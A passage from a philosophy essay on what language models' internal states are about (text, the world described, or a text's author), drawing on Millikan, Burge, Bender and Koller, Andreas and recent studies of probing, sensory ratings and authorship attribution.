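Another approach relies more on function. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because enough of them were flies, or at least food. Their blackness mattered only insofar as it went with being food. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who has developed a theory of this kind, focuses on which conditions helped cause the behavior to stabilize, and separates this from the question of how the internal state came to correlate with those conditions. The approach also explains how a state can be wrong. A frog that snaps at a pellet fails to get food, which is what kept the habit going.

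Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a researcher could look for such a state in a model, using the example of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. As with the count of a line's length, a probe can show that the model has the information, and an intervention can show that the model uses it. To show that the state can be mistaken, we also need an account of what it is supposed to track.

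Given such an account, the model's errors are useful evidence. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe should read "plural", and pushing the activation toward "singular" should fix the verb. But grammatical number is a feature of the text. To conclude that a state is about the boiler, one would also have to show that training selected it for tracking boilers.

### Structure, success and the capital of Poland

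Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what it would take to show that a model's internal state is about a distant cause and not the text. Williams starts with *structural correspondence*, a pairing of internal states with external things in which relations among the states preserve relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighboring places tend to be active together. This pattern of activity corresponds to the layout of the places, and in several models of route planning the rat uses the pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

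Researchers have also found correspondences in language models. For instance, words for similar colors tend to produce similar activations. Williams warns against reading too much into this, because with enough freedom in the pairing, one can match almost any structure to almost any other. For a correspondence to make a state about something, the system has to exploit it, and Williams divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and relevance to success.

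*Causal sensitivity* means that the system's processing responds to the internal relations in question. Suppose neurons differ slightly in color, and their shades happen to correlate with something in the environment. The shades represent nothing, partly because no process in the brain responds to them. Williams finds a more promising case in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how models name capital cities. At certain layers, the model added a vector to an activation that would otherwise have led to "Poland", and the result led to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in prompts about other countries pushed the model toward "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Often the vector only raised the city's rank among the possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect, so this is at most part of the mechanism. But it suggests that a relation between vectors can affect what a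 model does.

*Relevance to success* means that the system does well at its task because the internal structure matches the external one. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. That match would not explain how the frog catches flies, even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances in its own activity.

This second requirement is hard to check in a text-only model because the model may be relying on the statistics of words. Because people write about the world, the words for countries and capitals are related in text much as countries and capitals are related in the world. A model that relied on these word statistics would therefore have activations that matched the world, but only as a side effect.

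Which explanation is right depends partly on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a short while hardly anyone hears about it, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", as does a model that nobody has retrained. The model is internally the same whichever task we say it has. Its answer is now wrong if the task is to name the capital, but as good as ever if the task is to predict the most likely next word, because the texts haven't changed.

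Williams decides whether an internal state is about the text or a distant cause by looking at what stabilized the model's behavior. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, the algorithm favors the most likely continuation even if it is false. In post-training with human feedback, people compare answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness, and a second network learns from their preferences to score the model's answers. An answer can then score lower because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, while post-training can give a model tasks that include being right about the world.

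The task of the whole model doesn't determine what its internal states are about. A model that only predicts text might represent facts in order to make its predictions. For example, to continue an essay by someone with a poor grasp of geography, it might represent a country's true capital and use that to work out a plausible mistake. And a model whose task is to be accurate might rely only on word statistics, as long as these usually give the right answer.

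Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. It uses cases where word statistics probably don't match the facts. For example, people often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, but neither city is the capital. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which adjustment improves performance more. Performance here means text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and the number of true answers for a model with suitable post-training.

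In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the country each city was in. But neither model had post-training with human feedback, so on Williams's view true answers were the wrong measure of success. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a competing structure based on word statistics. Their result shows that the structure affects the models' answers, but not whether a correspondence with the cities' locations or with word statistics explains the models' success.

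### Whether post-training can direct a state at the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that post-training can supply functions directed at the world. They think a state can be about something only if it has a causal connection that carries information and a history that gave the state its function. Training text provides the connection, since people who dealt with the world wrote it, and feedback from people provides the history. Williams sees a significant hurdle for the informational connection because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or made up, so the words often occur without the things.

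Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people sense and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still only predict a record left by people's dealings with the world. It would have much the same distality problem, with recorded signals in place of tokens.

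There is less agreement about pre-training. Millière and Buckner, citing earlier work by Patrick Butlin, say that next-token prediction does not seem suited to giving states functions directed at the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think it could, because predicting text may select for states that track regularities in the world. If a model predicts text *by* tracking the world, then training selected it for both, just as, in Neander's example, evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding to worms by responding to light. But this assumes that the model tracks the world, and on Williams's rival explanation it does not.

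Cojocariu rejects the whole strategy, arguing that theories based on selection became credible through animals such as the frog, which goes hungry if its fly detector misfires. Nothing comparable happens to a model. People judge its sentences, and any connection it has with the world comes from them. Cojocariu also holds that organisms achieve real grounding by encountering things, as a child knows cats before learning the word, and that no test conducted in language could detect it. This last claim rests on a demanding view of grounding, and someone who only wants to know what a state is about need not accept it. The claim that a model's connection with the world comes from people is harder to dismiss.

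In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków just before post-training, and the raters haven't heard the news, so they prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków". The fact affects training only through what the raters believe, and when the two differ, the ratings depend on the belief. By Shea's test, the raters' beliefs are then at least as good a candidate as the facts for what post-training selects a state to track. The distality problem therefore recurs in training, where a causal chain runs from the fact to the rater's belief, the rating, the score and the change in the model's weights.

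This does not necessarily defeat the account. Food affects how many descendants a frog leaves only through a long series of events in its body, but we still count food as part of the explanation. Similarly, if raters check answers against good sources, the facts regularly affect which answers training reinforces. Automatic checks can tie training to the facts more directly, since a test that runs a program rewards working code even if every human reader expects it to fail. This works for facts about programs, but nobody can test the landlord's boiler to score a reply to the tenant.

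Post-training may also not give individual states new functions. The network already has many states when post-training starts, and post-training may mostly change how the model uses them. Suppose pre-training produced a state for Warsaw from word statistics. That state doesn't acquire a new function just because the finished model gives more accurate answers. One would have to show that post-training kept or altered the state because of the information it carried about Poland.

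## The world described as the distal object

A text-only model learns about a boiler from the writing of people who have looked at it, such as a landlord's letter. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that someone who understands ordinary speech normally perceives what the speech is about, directly and through the words. If that is true of people and extends to models, the boiler is the distal object, even though the model has contact only with the writing. The landlord and the letter are then part of the medium, like the light between a plate and an eye.

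### Hearing rain through words

Rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and on water, and people can hear it as rain each time. Millikan treats speech, literally, as another medium through which people can hear rain. In a passage quoted in Osorio-Kupferblum's *Hearing it rain*, Millikan writes that "rain has a different sound when the medium of transmission is the English language". In English it sounds like "It's raining!", and in French or German it sounds different again. This resembles perceptual constancy, because the sounds that reach the ear vary widely while the rain is the same.

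In *Direct Perception Through Language*, a chapter of the 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan claims that if A is a sign of B, and B is a sign of C, then A is also a sign of C. Millikan lives in a rural area where the power often fails. A certain sound heard from the bedroom is a sign that the dehumidifier has come on, which is a sign that the power is back. A child in the house could hear the sound as the power coming back without knowing that there is a dehumidifier. Similarly, a pattern on a rabbit's retina is a sign of a fox, and the rabbit can recognize the fox without representing the pattern.

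In Millikan's summer cabin, a sound indistinguishable from the dehumidifier's comes from the refrigerator and is a sign that there is still propane. So a listener has to be sensitive to the *domain* of a sign, the circumstances in which it carries its information. The chain from sound to dehumidifier to power holds because the sound signals the dehumidifier in the same circumstances in which the dehumidifier signals the power. If someone has just plugged the dehumidifier in, the sound is not a sign that a power cut has ended.

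With speech, the chain runs from the rain to the speaker's belief, then to the sentence and the hearer's belief. In Millikan's terms, the speaker translates a belief into a sentence and the hearer translates the sentence into a belief, normally without reasoning about words or the speaker's intentions. The underlying claim, quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, is that people usually read conventional signs the same way as natural ones.

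This would suit a text-only model well, because the model could be in a state about the boiler without representing the tokens or thinking about the landlord, just as the child hears the power come back without thinking about the dehumidifier. But the rule about chains doesn't solve the distality problem, since the sound is a sign of both the dehumidifier and the power. Something else has to determine that the child's state is about the power, perhaps that the child runs to turn on the television. For a model, we would need a similar fact about how it uses its state.

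### Jacob's objections

The philosopher Pierre Jacob has criticized Millikan's view in several works, including *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception*. He is more sympathetic to the tradition of Paul Grice, in which a hearer's task is to recognize what the speaker intends.

One objection is that a description can convey less detail than sight. Someone who sees a cup on a table in good light also sees its shape, size, color and position relative to them. Someone in the next room who is told that there is a cup on the table may have no definite expectation about any of these. The cup's position relative to the viewer matters most for action, because a person needs it to reach for the cup.

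Millikan accepts the difference but thinks perception through language is just as direct. In her view it merely has less content, because information about relations to the perceiver has dropped out. Osorio-Kupferblum replies that much more drops out. Someone who hears a dog called Fido bark can tell that Fido is agitated or hoarse, or has sneaked into the kitchen. The sentence "A dog is barking" supports far fewer beliefs. Hearing the bark also adds to the listener's memories of dogs, whereas understanding the sentence only draws on them.

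This objection also applies to a text-only model, and it matters a great deal for constancy. A visual system can work out a person's height because height and distance both affect the visual angle in a regular way. Osorio-Kupferblum reports that Millikan concedes that the light from a dog varies with many of the dog's properties, while the word "dog" has no such structure. Similarly, words about a big boiler are no bigger than words about a small one, so there is no formula for working back from the words to the boiler's size. Some text is an exception, such as a boiler control unit's log of the water temperature as 61, 58 and 54, where the numbers vary with the temperature.

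The missing relation to the perceiver doesn't deprive a model in an ordinary chat of anything it could use, because the model has no position from which the boiler is near or far. A model that runs commands on a computer is a partial exception. It can tell from the name of the current folder where it is in relation to the files, and it can act on that.

Jacob also points out that commands describe no fact. A speaker who says "Switch the boiler off" is asking the hearer to bring about a state of affairs that doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to perceive. Millikan could revise the thesis so that understanding a description is perceiving what it is about, and understanding a request is intending to do what would satisfy it. Jacob leaves open whether she would accept this. The same objection applies to models. In the tenant's message, the landlord's letter describes a boiler, but the question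 about what to do next describes nothing, so the world described can be the distal object for only part of what a model reads.

Speech can also be about things that nobody could perceive. Jacob's examples include the claims that there is no greatest integer and that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. A model may well treat "there is no greatest integer" and "for every whole number there is a bigger one" as the same claim. But integers don't cause anyone to write, so the two wordings can't have a distal cause in common. This doesn't affect the boiler example, but it shows that a model's responses can be stable where there is no distal object.

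Jacob's remaining objection is that hearers often need to know what the speaker has in mind. Following François Recanati, he gives four kinds of example:

- Someone in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago.
- A French speaker in Paris may use "the President" for the president of the United States.
- "Everyone is asleep" is normally about some household and not about everyone in the universe.
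- "John's book" may be the book that John wrote, bought, lost or has just mentioned.

To find the right domain in these cases, Jacob argues, the hearer has to represent some of the speaker's beliefs or assumptions.

A text-only model seems worse off here than a human listener, because it can't look around the room to see which book is on the table. It has only its context and training to narrow the domain. An address at the top of a letter can still show which boiler "the boiler" is, much as being in the cabin shows a listener what the sound means, so the model doesn't necessarily have to represent the writer's mind. "John's book" is harder, and I doubt that such clues are always enough.

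### Burge on understanding other people

Tyler Burge, whose criterion for objective representation is constancy, separates understanding speech from perceiving in "Content Preservation" (1993), and again in a paper on *interlocution*, his term for relying on what other people say or write. Graham (2018) explains the account in detail in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*.

When someone sees a red ball rolling and comes to believe that it is rolling, the perception and the belief have the same object, the ball. Speech is different because the listener perceives sounds but doesn't normally end up with a belief about them. The listener soon forgets the sounds and retains what the speaker put forward as true. Burge holds that we perceive the sounds or marks and *understand* the content.

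He adds that the two processes connect us with the world differently. A perception is of a red ball partly because perceptions of that type have lawlike causal relations to such objects. The relation between words and their subject matter is partly conventional and, in Burge's words, "involves a mind". For example, Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, denies that we may treat a clock's output as an assertion, so reading a clock isn't the same as taking someone's word for the time.

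By this standard, the boiler's error log is like the clock and unlike the landlord's letter. People chose the fault codes, but when the unit prints the code for low pressure, nobody is asserting that the pressure is low. If any text puts a model in something like perceptual contact with a boiler, the log is a better candidate than the letter.

Burge, like Millikan, thinks that people can understand some sentences without working out what the speaker intends. He distinguishes *comprehension*, which is fast, automatic and involves no inference by the person, from *interpretation*, which uses knowledge of the context. Comprehension is enough for "Cats are smaller than elephants", but a joke or "That is brand new" requires interpretation. Unlike Millikan, Burge doesn't think that people who comprehend the sentence about cats thereby perceive cats. Graham notes that Millikan's own example, "It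 is raining", has a hidden contextual element. The listener has to know where it is raining, so the example is not a pure case of comprehension.

In the 1990s Burge concluded from this account that a person could sometimes be justified a priori, meaning without support from sense experience, in believing that someone had made a certain assertion. He thought that perceiving the words might only trigger understanding, as a diagram can help someone grasp a proof without being evidence for the theorem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains why he gave this up. He had relied on cases where the justification survives even though the listener fails to perceive the words correctly. He later decided that it survives only because of a massive presumption that perception is reliable. He still holds that our basic trust in other people's words involves no inference.

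The change of mind concerns what supports a belief, and it seems not to affect the contrast between perceiving marks and understanding contents. That contrast is a good reason not to call a model's reading perception, but a weaker reason to deny that the model's states are about the world, because a person who understands the sentence about cats and elephants is thinking about cats and elephants. The harder problem is that the word "cat" is connected with cats through the minds and conventions of a community. A human reader belongs to that community, but it is disputed whether a model can inherit the connection from text alone.

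### The octopus and the catapult

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a language model trained only on text can't connect words with things in the world. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages, including those around the word "tree", until it can imitate either person quite well. Then one of them invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus is now stuck, because it has only had the form of the messages and can't connect them with things on land.

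In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein take no firm view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult. They consider conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. If the octopus can predict what the two people will write about the catapult, it carries information about the catapult. It is unclear whether the octopus has internal states that reflect the catapult's structure and affect its predictions, or whether any process selected it to track catapults.

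They also reply to the more general worry that a model has no causal contact with things. They point to an indirect causal chain from cats to text about cats to the model's activations. That chain is enough for a theory of representation that requires only a causal connection.

The reply refutes the claim that there is no causal chain. But the octopus has such a chain too, since the catapult caused its inventor to write about it and the message reached the octopus. Unless we want to say that this alone makes the octopus represent the catapult, a causal chain can't be sufficient for representation. The reply also leaves the distality problem unsolved.

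Goldstein and Levinstein give a more ambitious reply: a sufficiently capable reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text. Scientists infer microscopic things from patterns they can see, and an octopus with enough messages might infer islands, trees and people. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence of models doing this explicitly. The nearest evidence they discuss comes from a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read off the state of the board with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing that state changed the moves the model predicted.

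The octopus story now looks too pessimistic as a forecast of what a text-trained system can do. Current models can give sensible answers about a device a user has just invented and described. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, since they could say the model has learned more patterns of form. But it means their case can't rest on the system failing to give useful replies about the catapult.

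### Absent, future, false and fictional things

The causal reply seems strongest when the thing described exists and its effects reach the writer. It often works for absent things too. A plumber can write about a boiler that was scrapped in 1990, and the causal chain still starts with that boiler, just as light from a star can reach an eye after the star has burned out.

Future events can't cause present text. Goldstein and Levinstein have an answer elsewhere in their discussion, in an example borrowed from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A fall in air pressure causes both a drop in a barometer and a storm. The reading represents the storm although neither causes the other. Likewise, if the landlord writes that an engineer will come on Thursday, a booking may cause both the letter and the visit. But if the engineer's van breaks down on Thursday morning, the letter stays the same, so it is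 connected primarily to the booking. A prediction that the boiler will last until 2040 has even less connecting it to what it predicts.

When a text is false, its causal chain can still lead back to the right object, even though the text gives that object the wrong property. Suppose the landlord knows that the boiler is broken but writes that it works, to avoid paying for a repair. The broken boiler is still part of what caused the sentence. This resembles the illusion in which a gray surface looks white, except that the visual system makes a mistake about the light, while a model could read the landlord's letter perfectly and still be wrong about the boiler. Discounting the letter would require some view of its writer.

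Fiction is the hardest case for the causal reply. Real cats helped to cause both veterinary manuals and Lewis Carroll's description of the Cheshire Cat, but no real cat can vanish and leave its grin behind. Knowing that cats helped to cause a text is therefore not enough to identify which of its sentences describe real cats.

A capable model will say that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and that his friend is called Watson, however a user words the question. Its responses about Holmes may be as stable as its responses about a real Victorian detective, but the causal chain behind them goes back to Arthur Conan Doyle, not to a detective called Holmes. One could say that the object is a fictional character, an abstract thing that Conan Doyle created, but then it isn't a detective and has never lived anywhere. Or one could say that the model's state has no object, like astronomers'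 thoughts about Vulcan, a nonexistent planet they once believed in. Either way, stable responses to many wordings don't show that a state is tracking something in the world described.

A better test would change the facts, for example by supposing that London renamed Baker Street. If a reliable report appeared in the context, a model should change its answer about the name of the real street and keep its answer about where Holmes lives in the stories. It should also say that Holmes never existed. A model that passes treats fiction and factual text differently, as it would if it had formed a hypothesis about what produced each. But people also write about fiction differently from how they write about facts, so the word statistics Williams warns about might explain the same behavior.

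### What text carries about the senses and the body

Even true text about real things may convey some of their properties better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by having models rate about 4,442 words and comparing the results with human ratings from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500.

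Six of the rated features concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concern action with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. Seven others, including how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, are not tied to a particular sense or movement. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the people, but asked how much "human beings" experience each thing because the models had kept answering that they had no body. Each model did the task four times.

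The researchers then asked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Training data | Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
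| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did well on some features, such as pleasantness, where the correlation between average ratings from GPT-3.5 and from people was 0.90. But neither model reached the human level on any sensory or movement feature. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write about movement less often, or that knowing about it may depend more on having a body.

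They also suggest that training on images helps. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger for features more closely associated with vision in the human ratings. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, and some of the results fit this explanation poorly. Human ratings for taste are almost unrelated to those for vision, yet in the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell short by 2.79 standard deviations on taste and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Gemini, which was also trained on images, fell short by 5.03.

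Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4 and also struggled with finer sensory and motor features, which they take as support for their conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its result suggests that much of GPT-4's advantage doesn't depend on images. The low scores of the two older text-only models are therefore poor evidence of a fixed limit on what text can convey.

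A model that rates "flower" high for smell has learned that people smell flowers, which is a general fact about people and flowers. The rating doesn't show that the model has anything like the smell, and no particular flower caused the tokens it received. The study therefore measures what the model learned in training and provides little evidence about whether a model can track one flower through a changing stimulus.

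Wang and colleagues came closer to studying particular scenes. They gave text-only models from the Qwen3 family captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images and 975 sound recordings. They put each caption in a prompt that told the model to imagine seeing the scene, told it to imagine hearing the scene, or gave neither instruction. They then averaged the model's activations over the 128-token continuation it wrote. They compared these averages with the representations of two other models: a vision model trained only on images, which received the actual image, and an audio model trained only on sounds, which received the actual recording.

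The comparison uses nearest neighbors. For each caption, the researchers found the k other captions with the most similar activations in the language model, and the k images most similar to the caption's own image in the vision model. If 3 of 10 neighbors match, that caption scores 0.3, and the overall alignment is the average score. Alignment can be high when the two models group things in similar ways, even if their individual activations don't match.

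In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the prompt to see raised alignment with the vision model and lowered it with the audio model. The prompt to hear did the reverse. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without either prompt, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included one about a lizard and one about a cultural center. With the prompt to see, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest captions were about other kinds of food.

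The effect depended on the words the model wrote. The sensory prompts lowered alignment when the researchers measured activations from a single pass over the caption, before the model wrote a continuation. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words also lowered alignment. Adding ten random visual words to a caption lowered it too, so visual vocabulary isn't enough and the details have to suit the scene. A 14-billion-parameter model also answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about images, using captions that another model had written. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, or by about 55 questions.

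These results show that a text-only model has learned a good deal about how things look and sound, and that a prompt can bring this out. But the omelette in the continuation comes from what the model learned about the dish in general, as with Osorio-Kupferblum's sentence about the barking dog. If the plate in the photograph had been missing its omelette and the caption didn't say so, the model would still describe one. The continuation can't contain any information about that plate beyond what was in the caption, whereas someone looking at the plate keeps receiving light from it.

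## The author of the text as the distal object

The causal chain behind the Sherlock Holmes stories leads back to Arthur Conan Doyle, not to a detective. When a landlord writes a letter lying about a boiler, the letter still comes from the landlord, even though its description of the boiler is false. The author is also the nearer cause, because the boiler affects the letter through the landlord. If that is the only route, the letter can't carry more information about the boiler than about the landlord's state of mind.

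In 1934 the German psychologist Karl Bühler distinguished three functions of a linguistic sign. A sign represents things and states of affairs, expresses something about the sender, and appeals to the receiver for a response. If the landlord writes that the wretched boiler has broken down again, the sentence describes the boiler, expresses annoyance and perhaps appeals to the tenant for patience. These functions roughly match the three candidates for the distal object. The tenant can ignore the annoyance if hot water is the only concern, but it matters if the tenant wonders whether the landlord will ever pay for a repair.

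### Predicting a text by inferring its author

Next-token prediction rewards a model for working out what sort of person wrote the text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text claiming that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a model will predict the next sentence better if it can estimate what else such an author believes than if it relies on what most people write about root vegetables. Andreas proposes that models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models write.

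Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions on list A, a third believe those on list B, and the rest believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network of an older type to predict them.

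Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap. Half of all propositions in the encyclopedia then come from list A. But if an article starts with four propositions from list A, its author is 16 times as likely to be an A-believer as a believer in everything, because a believer in everything would start that way only (1/2)⁴ of the time. The probability that the next proposition comes from list A is 16/17 + (1/17 × 1/2), or about 97%. A network that ignored the author would assign it 50%.

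The trained network did represent the author. A probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition, that is about as good as possible, because one in 16 authors who believe everything will, by chance, start with five propositions from a single list. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by A-believers, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

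Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

Neither experiment separates the author from the text very well. An author in the encyclopedia is just a list of propositions, so a state about the author can't be distinguished from a state about which list the article uses. The unit in the review network could be about the reviewer's attitude or just the tone of the words. Still, it would be what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system trained to predict tokens can only track tokens. But we also can't infer that a model represents authors just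 because doing so would help it predict.

### One author across topics and genres

If tracking an author is like perceptual constancy, a model's response should stay the same when one person changes topic or genre, but change when someone else writes on the same topic in the same genre. The main difficulty is separating author from topic. If one person always writes about boilers and another about opera, a system that merely recognizes boilers will seem to recognize the first author until that author writes about something else.

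Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained language models to identify authors by their habits of language when topic is misleading. Their system beat earlier ones by 22.3 and 34.4 percentage points on two benchmarks, measured by how often a match appeared among the top eight results. But *AuthBench* (2026), a collection of 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages, reports that performance still varies substantially with genre, length and language.

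Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether general-purpose models can name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Their largest set held 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities were ever public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for about 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

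Unlike the tenant's boiler, a reviewer a model can name probably left traces in the training text. The same person is then a cause of both the review in the context and part of the training text. Because the reviews were never public, the model must have learned about the reviewer from other writing, presumably including research papers. It therefore seems to apply what it learned from one genre to another.

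It is less clear that the ability to identify an author carries over from one topic to another, because reviewers usually judge work close to their own. Desai and colleagues tested the effect of topic on 34 new papers. When they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When asked who wrote the full text, the model was right for 76% of the papers. Knowing who works on what therefore explains much of the success. Style need not account for all the rest, because the full text also contains more about the topic.

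Style does matter for some texts. In another test, Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. The accuracy of the two models they tested fell from about 41% to about 15% on a smaller set of private reviews, and fell less on papers and stories.

Naming a text's author is more like recognizing a friend's voice on the phone than like size constancy, which lets people judge even a stranger's height. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it had rated as most familiar, and for none by people it had rated as completely unfamiliar. A model might also be able to tell that two texts come from the same unknown person, but asking it for names can't show that.

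Recognizing a person from their writing may also depend on facts about their life. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a web-connected model summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed. It identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. At 99% precision, a separate profile-matching method found 45.1% of the matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn, but only 2.8% of those between movie communities on Reddit. The datasets differ in several ways, but people discussing films probably reveal less about their jobs and education.

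### The author, the narrator and a shared style

Dr. Watson narrates most of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Knowing what Watson believes helps predict his next sentence, and he believes that Holmes exists, which Conan Doyle did not. Andreas's proposal covers both men, because it includes people mentioned in a text and the person who produced it. But only Conan Doyle caused the text, so a model could track Watson very well from one story to the next without thereby tracking any distal cause.

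Models can also identify the real author of a story. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". Together, these two cues favor a particular writer more strongly than either does alone. By Dretske's argument about the kangaroo rat and the snake, a state that many different cues can produce is more plausibly about the person than about any one feature of the prose.

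But many writers can share a style. The landlord's letter may come from a letting agency's template, in which case its polite opening isn't evidence of the landlord's manners. Desai and colleagues found something similar when they asked models which company's AI had written a text. Their three best-performing models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts written by Moonshot's model Kimi K3. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot trained models on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance.

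Imitation can cause the same mistake. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the community. They then asked it who had written each comment. Among 166 users whom the model had rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it wrongly named 74 as the author of at least one imitation. The model's state could still be about a person rather than a style, because a wax apple can also fool someone who perceives real apples perfectly well.

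A text can also have more than one author. If the landlord asks a chatbot to polish the letter, the claim about the boiler comes from the landlord, but much of the wording comes from the chatbot. Desai and colleagues tested whether models can make this distinction, using 860 documents in which a person or an AI had supplied the ideas and a person or an AI had supplied the prose. Averaged over the four combinations, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the prose for 94% of documents and the source of the ideas for 97%. When a person had written prose based on an AI's ideas, Google's Gemini 4 Argon always recognized the prose as human but recognized the ideas as an AI's only 30% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether the boiler works needs to track the source of the claim, which may differ from the source of the wording.

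### The author compared with the lighting

Just as the light that reaches an eye depends on both the surface and the illumination, a text depends on both how things are and who is reporting. The word "good" in a restaurant review could come from a good restaurant or from a reviewer who praises everything.

Suppose a restaurant is good with probability 0.5. The reviewer is equally likely to be a *reporter*, who says "good" of 90% of good places and 10% of bad ones, or a *flatterer*, who says "good" 95% of the time regardless. If the place is good, the probability of reading "good" is the average of 0.9 and 0.95, which is 0.925. If the place is bad, it is the average of 0.1 and 0.95, which is 0.525. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the place is good after one "good" is

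0.925 ÷ (0.925 + 0.525) ≈ 0.64.

The word "good" is also evidence about the reviewer. Flatterers use it nearly twice as often as reporters do, so the probability that the reviewer is a reporter falls from 0.50 to 0.34.

Now suppose the same reviewer has already praised three places that we know are bad. A reporter would do this with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, and a flatterer with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. The chance that the reviewer is a reporter is now about 1 in 860. If the reviewer then calls a new place good, the probability that it is good stays at about 0.50. The table adds two other histories, with both probabilities calculated the same way.

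| What the reviewer has done before | Probability of being a reporter | Probability that the new place is good after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing we know of | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Praised three bad places | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Criticized three bad places | 0.9998 | 0.90 |
| Praised three places of unknown quality | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The other reviews serve the same purpose as the neighboring surfaces that help a visual system estimate the light. As the last row shows, they help even if we don't know the truth about any of the restaurants. Half of all restaurants are bad, so a reporter would seldom praise three in a row. Like the assumption that the brightest surface is white, this inference usually works but can mislead, because a reporter who happens to have visited only good restaurants will look like a flatterer.

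The comparison with lighting has limits. A stronger lamp increases the light from every surface without changing the ratios, so it is more like a generous critic who adds a star to every review. We can use that critic's reviews, but not the flatterer's, to tell which places are better. An author's reliability can also vary with the subject. For example, a landlord may be honest about the rent but not about the boiler.

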